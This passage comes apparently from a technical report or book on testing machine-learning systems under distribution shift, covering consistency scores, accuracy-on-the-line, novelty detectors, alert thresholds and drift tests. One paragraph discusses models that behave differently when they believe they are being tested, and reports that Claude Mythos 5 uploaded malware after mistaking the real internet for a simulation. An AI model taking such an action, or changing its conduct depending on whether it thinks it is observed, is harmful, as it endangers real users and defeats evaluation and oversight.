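Reproducing both changes also gave the best estimates in most of the other comparisons. An exception was loan defaults when data went missing, where assuming no change gave more accurate estimates of a measure that balances missed defaults against false alarms. When the researchers estimated the value of a repair, including the change in population reduced the average error in every comparison they reported.

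They also followed the cancellation model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6 the biggest fault was a failed lookup of customer profiles, which affected many customers, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous fault in the payment data mattered more. In week 8 the method missed a sharp fall in performance that the simulated faults had not caused. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

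That miss points to the method's main weakness. It assumes that cases that look alike on the unaffected fields have the same right answers as before, so it can't reproduce a concept shift that nobody has described. In most of the experiments, the researchers specified exactly which faults they had introduced. When they specified only some of four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as they left out more. Nobody has yet tried the method on real incidents in a working company.

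### Reporting more than an average

A single average would hide most of what these tests show. A useful report also gives the error rate for the worst group and the gap in error rate between familiar and unfamiliar cases. For the insurer, these are 40% and 36 points.

If the groups are small, chance can determine which one scores worst. Suppose the insurer tests 50 claims from each of ten regions, and the true error rate is 4% in all of them. There is about a 39% chance that at least one region will show an error rate of 10% or more. The insurer should test more claims from a region that looks bad before redesigning anything.

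If a system's answers vary, the report should include its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in a family's several attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

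Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes scattered at random, will answer the same question correctly four times in a row only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it always failed the same 3% of questions, the figure would stay at 97%. Consistency scores therefore help separate scattered mistakes from fixed ones. An operator could catch many scattered mistakes by asking again and comparing the answers, but that doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

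Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

Weaker models can look respectable on a single try and still be very inconsistent. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about changes in land seen in satellite images, asked models 226 questions three times each. Its counts give these figures for three of the models:

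| Model | Right at least once | Average single try | Right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 62% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 40% | 19% |

Someone who can check the answers and retry would care about the first column, while an automated process that acts on every answer depends on the other two. The strongest model also may not be the most consistent. *SO-Arena* (2026) scores 18 models separately for performance and for reliability, which includes whether a model gives the same answer when the options are reordered. The two most reliable models ranked sixth and eighth for performance.

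### Whether the best model at home is the best abroad

Testing on unfamiliar cases takes time and money, and for a while it seemed less necessary because a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and plotted each one's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. On a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 models tested on a fresh set of everyday photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on later satellite images. Longer training, more data and different settings moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

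The line meant that models kept their ranking on the unfamiliar data, even though nearly all of them did worse on it. A developer could therefore choose the model with the best score on familiar data and expect it to be the best elsewhere too.

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. In one dataset, models were used to detect tumours in tissue samples from several familiar hospitals and from a new one, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on samples from the new one.

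In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same tumour data. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. Within almost every network, longer training raised accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Earlier researchers had missed this pattern because they plotted different networks together, each trained for a fixed time. Teney and colleagues found similar reversals, to different extents, in four of five other datasets.

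Shortcuts like the ink marks around skin lesions can explain such a reversal. Sanyal and colleagues traced other reversals to wrong labels and irrelevant features, and proved a lower bound on the error on shifted data in a simple linear model. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is common in popular tests because those tests don't include changes that make a shortcut harmful.

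Even where the line holds on average, it may fail for some groups. Suppose model A beats model B at the first hospital. At a second hospital, A is right for 90% of the common cases and B for 80%, but among the remaining fifth of patients, A is right for 50% and B for 70%. A still wins overall, by 82% to 78%, so the ranking seems to have carried over. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a program that searches for such groups. In some standard tests, it found groups that made up more than half of the unfamiliar cases, and within those groups, models with higher accuracy on familiar cases did worse.

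The researchers set aside cases that were simply difficult, and many of the groups made medical sense. This makes it less likely that the groups were just collections of hard or unlucky cases, which is a concern because a search for exceptions will usually find some. Jarvis reports in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

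One unfamiliar test is not enough to settle the choice either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. One model scored 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also compared each score with the one predicted from accuracy on familiar data. Doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse, depending on the model. The study covered only older models of up to 32 billion parameters and a single task, but it suggests that no single test should be treated as a measure of general robustness.

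Accuracy on familiar inputs is still useful for choosing a model. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared it with accuracy on a single held-out combination of features. Familiar accuracy was usually the better guide, yet the models it selected averaged 9.26% less accuracy than the best available choice. A sensible developer would use it to discard weak models, then compare the rest on several different unfamiliar tests, looking at both the worst result and the average. Models with slightly lower familiar accuracy should stay in the comparison, because Teney and colleagues found some of the best performers among them. The developer should keep one unfamiliar test unused until after choosing a model.

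### Shifts nobody imagined and tests a model recognises

All of these tests cover only shifts that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in which a pedestrian ended up under the wheels of a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, and ask whether any test set would have included it. They add that testers seem to keep finding new strange cases, however many they collect. The insurer can hold out each heading on its form in turn and still not test the system on a claim that fits none of them.

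Large models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may already include a test meant to be unfamiliar. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests this may have happened with the standard image tests, on which the model CLIP does very well without special training. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and published only about a fifth of them, which should keep the rest unfamiliar for longer.

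Some models may also behave differently if they conclude that they are being tested. The insurer's scorecard can't do this, because it always gives the same form the same total. A language model working as an agent can pick up clues from its surroundings, but it can mistake a test for real use or real use for a test. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malware after mistaking the real internet for a simulation. One incident isn't enough to tell how often such beliefs change a model's behaviour, but it shows why good conduct in an obvious simulation is weak evidence about conduct outside one. Developers can make tests more realistic by replaying requests from real users. But for an agent that acts on the internet, they must either simulate the internet, which the agent may notice, or give it real access and risk real harm.

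## Flagging single inputs the system was not built for

Testing before release can't cover every kind of claim, so the insurer also needs a way to detect strange claims as they arrive. A detector checks each input individually and can flag it before anyone knows the right answer.

### Checks on explicit rules

A rule-based system can flag many unfamiliar inputs without statistics. The insurer's program already compares each claim with the ranges, categories and combinations in its operating domain. It can also record which lines of the scorecard gave a claim its points, and flag the claim if no line for the item or the cause of damage applied. The program can record conflicts between lines just as easily. If one line adds 40 points and another takes 40 away, the claim gets the same total as one to which neither line applied, although the two claims may have little in common. Each flag comes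 with a reason that a handler can read.

Checking for combinations of answers the insurer has never seen is more practical with pairs of answers than with whole forms. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in over a million ways, and the insurer receives about 730,000 claims a year. If every version were equally likely, about half of this year's claims would be new combinations even though nothing had changed. The true share would be lower because real answers cluster. The 20 questions make 190 pairs with four possible answers each, so the program has only 760 combinations to count. This check will miss a claim that is unusual only in three answers taken together.

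### Novelty scores for learned models

A neural network has no explicit rules that can fail to apply, and it returns an answer for any input. Engineers therefore calculate a novelty score from quantities inside the network. An image classifier first turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation h. The final layer uses h to calculate a score f for each class, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities p. In the formulas below, a higher novelty score means a less familiar input.

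| Novelty score | Formula | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 − max p | The model's probabilities |
| Energy | −log(sum of e^f over all classes) | The model's class scores |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value of (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) over all classes | Training examples with their classes |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from h to its k-th closest training example | Stored representations of the training examples |
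| Disagreement | H(average p) − average H(p) | Several separately trained models |

Here μ is the average representation of a class, S is a covariance matrix, which describes how the representations spread around those averages, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. *MM++* (2026) uses the opposite sign for most of these formulas, so a high value means a familiar input.

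One way to flag unfamiliar inputs is to look at the model's highest class probability and count a low value as a sign of novelty. But a familiar claim can get a high novelty score because it is on the borderline between paying and refusing, and a strange claim can get a low one because it contains something the model strongly associates with one answer. Some networks even become more confident on inputs far from their training data.

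Energy reflects the overall size of a model's scores, which softmax discards. If a model gives two classes scores of 8 and 6, softmax gives the first class a probability of 88%. Scores of 2 and 0 also give 88%, because softmax depends only on the difference between scores. The energy is −8.1 in the first case and −2.1 in the second, so the second input looks less familiar. This helps if familiar inputs usually produce large scores, but an unfamiliar input that happens to score highly for some class still won't be flagged.

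Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest class, allowing for how much familiar examples vary in each direction. Suppose h has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 5 and 1. An input 5 away from the centre in only the first number has a squared distance of 1, while an input 5 away in only the second has a squared distance of 25. The method assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. It also has to estimate that shape, and *CORE* (2026) reports that the estimate can collapse when h contains many numbers. According to *MahaVar* (2026), Müller and Hein made the method more robust by first scaling every representation to the same length, which brings the clouds closer to the assumed shape.

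Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the training data. It typically fails through hubness, where a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of many other points. *CORE* explains that this can make a strange input look deceptively close to familiar ones.

Disagreement between models helps show whether a prediction is uncertain because each model is unsure or because the models contradict each other. If two models both give a claim a 50% chance of deserving payment, the average is 50% and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The disagreement score misses errors when all the models have learned the same shortcut and make the same confident mistake.

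### Thresholds and the usual measures

The operator flags every input whose novelty score exceeds a threshold. The insurer could set the threshold using familiar cases alone, for example at the value that only 5% of last year's claims exceed. It could then estimate how many familiar claims it would flag, but it would need examples of novel claims to estimate how many of those it would flag.

The usual measure of a detector's performance is the area under its ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of novel inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

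Another common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of positives. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. If novel inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is a false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. Many papers instead count familiar inputs as positive, which makes it a miss rate, the share of novel inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

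The two can differ widely. Suppose novelty scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs, and one with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 for novel inputs. Catching 95% of novel inputs then means flagging 90% of familiar ones, while accepting 95% of familiar inputs means accepting 43% of novel ones. A paper could report either the 90% or the 43% as this detector's FPR@95.

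### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the insurer's detector catches 95% of novel claims and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones.

| Novel claims among 2,000 | Novel claims flagged | Familiar claims flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 380 | 475 | 20% |
| 20 | 19 | 396 | 415 | 4.6% |

Let π be the share of claims that are novel, t the share of novel claims the detector catches, and f its false alarm rate. Both t and f are the same in the two rows. The share of flags that are right is πt / (πt + (1 − π)f), so when novel claims are rare, even a modest false alarm rate produces far more wrong flags than right ones. The number of flags falls only from 475 to 415 when the number of novel claims falls by four fifths, so it is a poor estimate of how many novel claims there are.

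If the scores for novel and familiar claims follow bell curves of equal width, this detector's AUROC is 0.96, which would look excellent in a paper. But the handlers already receive the one claim in five that is doubtful. If doubt and novelty flags are unrelated, they would now receive about 780 claims a day, and they can decide only 500.

The insurer could raise the threshold until the detector flags only 1% of familiar claims. With the same bell curves, it would then catch 56 of 100 novel claims and flag 19 familiar ones. Three quarters of the flags would be correct, and the handlers would receive about 460 claims a day. But the detector would miss 44 novel claims instead of five.

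*A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu) proposes a decision rule that, as cases arrive, controls the expected share of flags that are false. This is closer to what a handler cares about than a fixed false alarm rate, but it can't remove the trade-off. With 20 novel claims a day, a detector that catches 95% of them must keep its false alarm rate below 1% for even half its flags to be right.

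A flag on a familiar claim can still be useful, because the scorecard gets 4% of familiar claims wrong. If errors are equally common among flagged and unflagged claims of each kind, the 475 flags in the first row include 38 wrong decisions on novel claims and about 15 on familiar ones. That is 53 of the day's 116 wrong decisions. The share of novel claims that are decided wrongly without a flag falls from 40% to 2%. But the scorecard would have decided the other 422 flagged claims correctly, including 57 novel ones.

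### Whether the scores answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure how unsure a model is about which known class to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual the model's internal representation of the input is. Neither necessarily shows whether an input is unfamiliar, because a classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart.

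Researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li, Lu and colleagues then measured how much a better distance formula could help. For several larger models, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the representations of both familiar and novel images. A real detector would not have the novel examples. On a difficult set of novel images, even the oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, but the oracle could draw only flat boundaries, so a more flexible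 one might have done somewhat better.

Irrelevant features caused another part of the error. Keeping only the directions in the representation that best separated novel from familiar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so an operator would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing them.

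Confidence scores failed in both of the ways described earlier. Many familiar photographs received low scores because they show several objects that the models could have named. The scores separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models also gave pictures of striped textures, which matched none of their classes, scores as high as those for familiar pictures. Across 14 models and three sets of novel images, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel ones.

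The usual remedies have problems too. Disagreement among models can flag a novel input, but it shrinks as the models train on more familiar data, and with unlimited data it would vanish even on novel inputs. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when later novelties resembled the training examples for that class. A model trained with cups and skyscrapers as the examples flagged bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to give low-confidence predictions on images from outside its classes usually helped it detect new classes, but reduced its accuracy by over 10% on unfamiliar pictures of its training classes.

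Estimating each input's probability under the familiar distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Lu and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learned how common each breed was would typically rate a dog as 100 times more novel than a cat. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that low probability is a poor test and instead defend a likelihood ratio, which compares an input's probability under two distributions. Li, Lu and colleagues also consider this ratio the right quantity in principle. But to calculate it exactly, the operator would need to know how novel inputs are distributed.

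A detector can appear to fail because its training data included the kind of input it was meant to flag. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The supposedly novel documents were memos, which the training data also contained. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran presents this as a complement to the objection rather than a rebuttal. In 19 settings without this mistake, a classifier trained on labelled novel examples separated novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

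A stronger reply comes from an experiment on whether detectors merely pick up a model's own mistakes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared three scores on 56 versions of the image classifier ResNet-50. One was GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network. These are the average AUROCs, as percentages:

| What the score has to separate | Highest class probability | Nearest neighbour | GRAM |
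|---|---|---|---|
| Novel images from familiar ones the model gets right | 90.7% | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Novel images from familiar ones the model gets wrong | 67.7% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Right answers from wrong ones on familiar images | 84.8% | 63.2% | 50.0% |

GRAM detected novel images equally well whether or not the model was right about the familiar ones, so it was measuring something other than the model's uncertainty. This weakens the claim that such detectors can't measure novelty at all. It doesn't rebut the dog example, because the averages include images that are easy to recognize as novel, such as handwritten digits. The last row also shows that a good novelty detector can be useless for finding ordinary mistakes.

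### Detectors aimed at likely errors

Many operators care more about whether the system will get an input wrong than about whether the input is new. *TrustLoRA* (2025) calls this task failure detection. An ideal detector would accept a cartoon cat that the model correctly labels a cat, but reject a cat that the model labels a dog and any input that belongs to none of the model's classes.

Shin and Kim compared 20 detectors on part of this task. They used blurred, drawn and otherwise unusual pictures of familiar classes, and measured how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the average AUROCs over 77 kinds of shift:

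| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The highest class probability, the simplest score, beat the more elaborate novelty scores on all three models. On ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing because it tended to give higher novelty scores to images the model got right than to those it got wrong. The test somewhat favours the highest class probability because it contains no new classes.

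CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, supplements the confidence score with a distance. They point out that confidence responds to small changes in an image's representation along only one direction, while the representation in ViT-B/16 has 768 dimensions. CANARY removes the directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, since the final layer already uses much of that information. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th-nearest correctly classified image of the predicted class. It then converts the distance and the confidence to percentile ranks and combines them, giving most of the weight to confidence.

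On the main measure, the method did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the average gains were small, from 0.001 to 0.009 in AUROC on the models in the table. It also can't catch a confident mistake about an image that looks typical of the wrong class.

Another approach is to score the input's familiarity and the model's confidence separately, and accept an answer only if each score passes its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that this helped most when the novel inputs were very different from the familiar ones, and only marginally when they were similar.

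They also tested whether thresholds carry over from one kind of novelty to another. They chose thresholds using one set of everyday photographs as the novel inputs, then tested them on handwritten digits. Their measure, F1, is higher when a system accepts more correct answers and fewer wrong answers or novel inputs.

| Thresholds | Confidence only | Novelty score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on photographs | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
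| Best possible for digits | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Adding the second score to confidence improved performance by 1.6 points, while using thresholds suited to the wrong kind of novelty lowered it by 5.9. Setting the thresholds well may therefore help an operator more than adopting a more sophisticated detector, but choosing the best thresholds in advance would require knowing what kind of novelty was coming.

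### Results on current tests

No detector is best for every model and every kind of novel input. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their 56 versions of ResNet-50 and eight sets of novel images. The kind of novelty explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and model explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Training methods that raised a model's accuracy above the standard version's tended to make novelty slightly harder to detect. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard version, which their developers had probably used to test them. An operator should therefore retest a detector whenever the model changes.

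Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones remain the hardest to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies models trained on a single type of image, such as skin lesions. One detector had an FPR@95 of 1.09% on images from outside the domain and 81.21% on new classes within it. With similar rates, a detector for a skin lesion classifier would notice nearly all unrelated images, such as photographs of cars, but miss most images of new lesion types, an error a clinic has more reason to fear. The paper calls detection within the domain "largely unsolved".

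Published results may also be too optimistic because researchers often tune detectors on examples of novel inputs. A detector can learn to recognise the dataset those examples came from, and a test on held-out images from the same dataset would not reveal this. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests detectors on a dataset not used to fit them, and attributes an inflated gain to this effect. Krumpl et al. (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, cite medical and industrial benchmarks in which many detectors' performance varied substantially outside the settings where researchers developed them.

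Most of this evidence concerns images, but the insurer's claims are rows in a table. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) describes two ways to build tests for medical records. One treats patients over 70 as familiar and younger ones as novel. The other multiplies a single field by a chosen factor, producing records that range from slightly odd to absurd. The insurer could do the same with customers' ages and claim amounts, and leave at least one kind of novelty out of the tuning.

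### How well the scores carry over to language models

Language models produce a representation for every token, so a detector has to combine many of them into one score. Averaging them is simple but loses detail. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses information from individual tokens instead. This cut the FPR@95 from 27.84% to 4.67% for a model that summarises news, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for one that translates English into French, where the method was still of little use.

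Li, Lu and colleagues tested confidence scores on BART, an older language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. They then gave it pairs based on picture captions. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 95% or 96% of the new ones, depending on which confidence score was used, so it did not separate new pairs from familiar ones. But the task was the same for both, so if BART judged most of the caption pairs correctly, an operator would have had little reason to flag them.

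Novel inputs are harder to define for general-purpose language models. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that researchers usually test novelty detectors by training a small model on one dataset and trying it on another, which gives a clear boundary between familiar and novel. Retraining a large language model for each test would be far too expensive. Scores based on internal layers also take a lot of computation, and many companies don't give users access to those layers.

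Some researchers have therefore moved from detecting unusual questions to detecting false answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts novelty scores to predict whether a model's answer is wrong, and reports better results than several existing methods on reasoning tasks. The method uses the model's internal representations, so it suits an operator who runs the model rather than one who receives only its text.

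## Detecting change in the inputs when the right answers are unknown

A detector that checks claims one at a time can miss a new kind of claim that looks ordinary on the form, but many such claims together may still change the totals. Suppose the insurer's form asks for the cause of damage, and last year 60% of claims were for accidents, 30% were for thefts and 10% came under "other". The 100 claims of the new kind each day all arrive under "other", while the 1,900 familiar ones keep last year's proportions. Accidents now make up 57% of the day's 2,000 claims, thefts 28.5% and "other" 14.5%, so the share under "other" has grown by almost half.

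Operators monitor a system's inputs because the right answers often come late. A bank's scorecard may predict whether a borrower will default in the next 12 months, so the bank has to wait a year to count the mistakes (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), describes change in the data as a common stand-in for performance. But Leest and colleagues cite evidence that measures of change correlate only weakly with losses in performance, so an operator who detects a change still has to work out whether it is harmful.

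### Choosing what to compare

All the tests below compare a batch of old cases, called the reference, with a window of recent ones. The reference should come from a period when the operator knew the error rate was acceptable. If the reference already contained a problem, the tests would treat it as normal.

A reference can be fixed, or it can move so that it is always the batch just before the current window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Suppose the share under the "other" heading grew by 0.1 percentage points a day for 45 days instead of jumping. Comparing each day with the day before would never reveal the trend, because chance alone gives the difference between the two shares a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. A fixed reference would reveal it, because the final share of 14.5% is nearly seven standard deviations of a single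 day's share above last year's 10%.

A fixed reference also causes alarms about changes that happen every year, such as a rise in bicycle thefts each summer. The insurer can avoid many of these alarms by comparing each month with the same month last year.

The size of the window also affects which changes can be detected. The insurer receives about 83 claims in an average hour, and the hourly share under "other" has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so a rise of 4.5 points would not stand out. Over a whole day, the standard deviation falls to 0.67 points. Longer windows make smaller changes detectable, but they add to the detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful shift and the alarm.

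### Testing one field at a time

Banks usually check their scorecards with the population stability index. If q is a category's old share and P is its new share, then

index = sum of (P − q) × ln(P/q) over all categories

A value below 0.1 customarily means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The insurer's three headings contribute 0.0015, 0.0008 and 0.0167, which add up to 0.019, or no substantial change by this convention.

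The chi-squared test compares the number of cases observed in each category, O, with the number expected, E:

chi-squared = sum of (O − E)² / E

At last year's proportions, the insurer would expect 1,200 accidents, 600 thefts and 200 others. The sum is 3 + 1.5 + 40.5, or 45. With three categories the test has two degrees of freedom, because the third count follows from the other two and the total. If nothing had changed, the sum would exceed 6 on about one day in 20 and reach 45 less than once in a billion days.

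The two results are compatible because the index measures the size of a change, while the chi-squared test measures how unlikely a change that large would be by chance. For small changes, chi-squared is roughly the index multiplied by the number of cases, so the same index is stronger evidence of a real change in a larger sample. If a small branch received 50 claims a day, its index would exceed 0.1 on about one day in eleven even if nothing had changed. The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period but not the other, as would happen if the insurer added a heading to its form.

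The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the usual choice for numbers such as the amount claimed. For each possible amount, it calculates the shares of old and new claims at or below that amount, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of last year's claims were for £200 or less, compared with 64% of today's, the gap at £200 is 6 points. For a day's 2,000 claims, a largest gap above about 3 points would be unusual if the pattern of amounts hadn't changed. The test needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit a field such as the cause of damage.

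With enough data, any of these significance tests will flag a trivial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a population that goes from 50% men to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.15%, yet few analysts would care about the difference. They suggest measures of size that don't depend on the number of cases. Here are three of these for the insurer's day, beside the two results above:

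| Measure | Result | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 0.019 | 0.1 |
| Weighted effect size | 0.062 | 0.1 |
| Overlap between old and new shares | 95.5% | None |
| Largest relative change in a category | 45% | Chosen by the operator |
| Chi-squared | 45 | 6 |

The largest relative change is the only measure of size here that makes the growth of "other" look serious. But it often flags fields with many small categories, where a few extra cases can double a share.

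The customary limit of 0.1 would warn this insurer dangerously late. The index would reach it only when the new claims made up about an eighth of the stream, and by then the overall error rate would be 8.5%, more than twice last year's. With a lower limit, the warning would come earlier, but the index still would not measure errors. If the extra claims under "other" were of a familiar kind that the scorecard handles well, every number in the table would be the same, but the scorecard would still make 80 wrong decisions a day instead of 116.

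### Testing whole inputs

Tests on single fields can't detect a change in how the fields are related. Suppose that of every 100 patients at a clinic, 40 are older women, 10 are older men, 10 are younger women and 40 are younger men. If the clinic then starts to see 10 older women, 40 older men, 40 younger women and 10 younger men, half its patients are still women and half are still older. Separate tests on sex and age would find no change, even though most of the older patients used to be women and are now men.

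A kernel two-sample test compares complete inputs. It first gives every pair of cases a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new

A program can compare a batch of old claims with a batch of new ones by measuring how similar the claims are to each other. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old claims to the average between pairs of new claims, then subtracts twice the average between old and new claims. The result should be close to zero if the two batches come from the same distribution. If the three averages are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, the result is 0.10. To find out whether 0.10 is unusual, the program mixes the batches, divides them at random into two groups of the original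 sizes, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this many times and counts how often the result is at least 0.10. Most of the computing time goes into comparing pairs, since 2,000 old claims and 2,000 new ones make about eight million pairs.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each batch for training and the other half for testing. If it is right significantly more than 50% of the time on the test half, the batches differ. Suppose the insurer tries this with 2,000 of last year's claims and 2,000 of today's. The test half contains 1,000 claims from each period, including about 50 of the new kind. On average, a classifier could at best recognise those 50 and call everything else old, so it would be right 1,050 times out of 2,000, or 52.5%. Random guessing would do at least that well a little more than 1% of the time. The chi-squared test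 on the one field that changed gave a far clearer result, but the insurer had to be checking that field. The classifier can search all the fields at once and list the claims that look newest.

### What the comparisons found

In their influential paper *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. They simulated ten types of shift, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing most of one class. They varied the strength of the shifts and the share of images affected, and set each test to a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

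| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on the model's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier for old and new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

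The best overall method used the probabilities the monitored model already produces, so an operator could easily add it to an existing system. Rabanser and colleagues combined the separate tests using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. They were surprised that this did about as well as the kernel test. Shifts that affected fewer images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the best method found 84% of shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

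Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, a model was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The tests correctly detected the change, but the model was just as accurate. The tests also detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which many researchers had treated as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. This shift was highly statistically significant but made no practical difference to the classifier.

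Pullu and colleagues later reproduced the main results closely, then tried the methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They used 11 columns and added artificial changes that were sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. A faster, approximate version of the kernel test detected 80.4% of the strong changes, with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. It could not reliably detect changes that altered fewer than 0.6% of rows.

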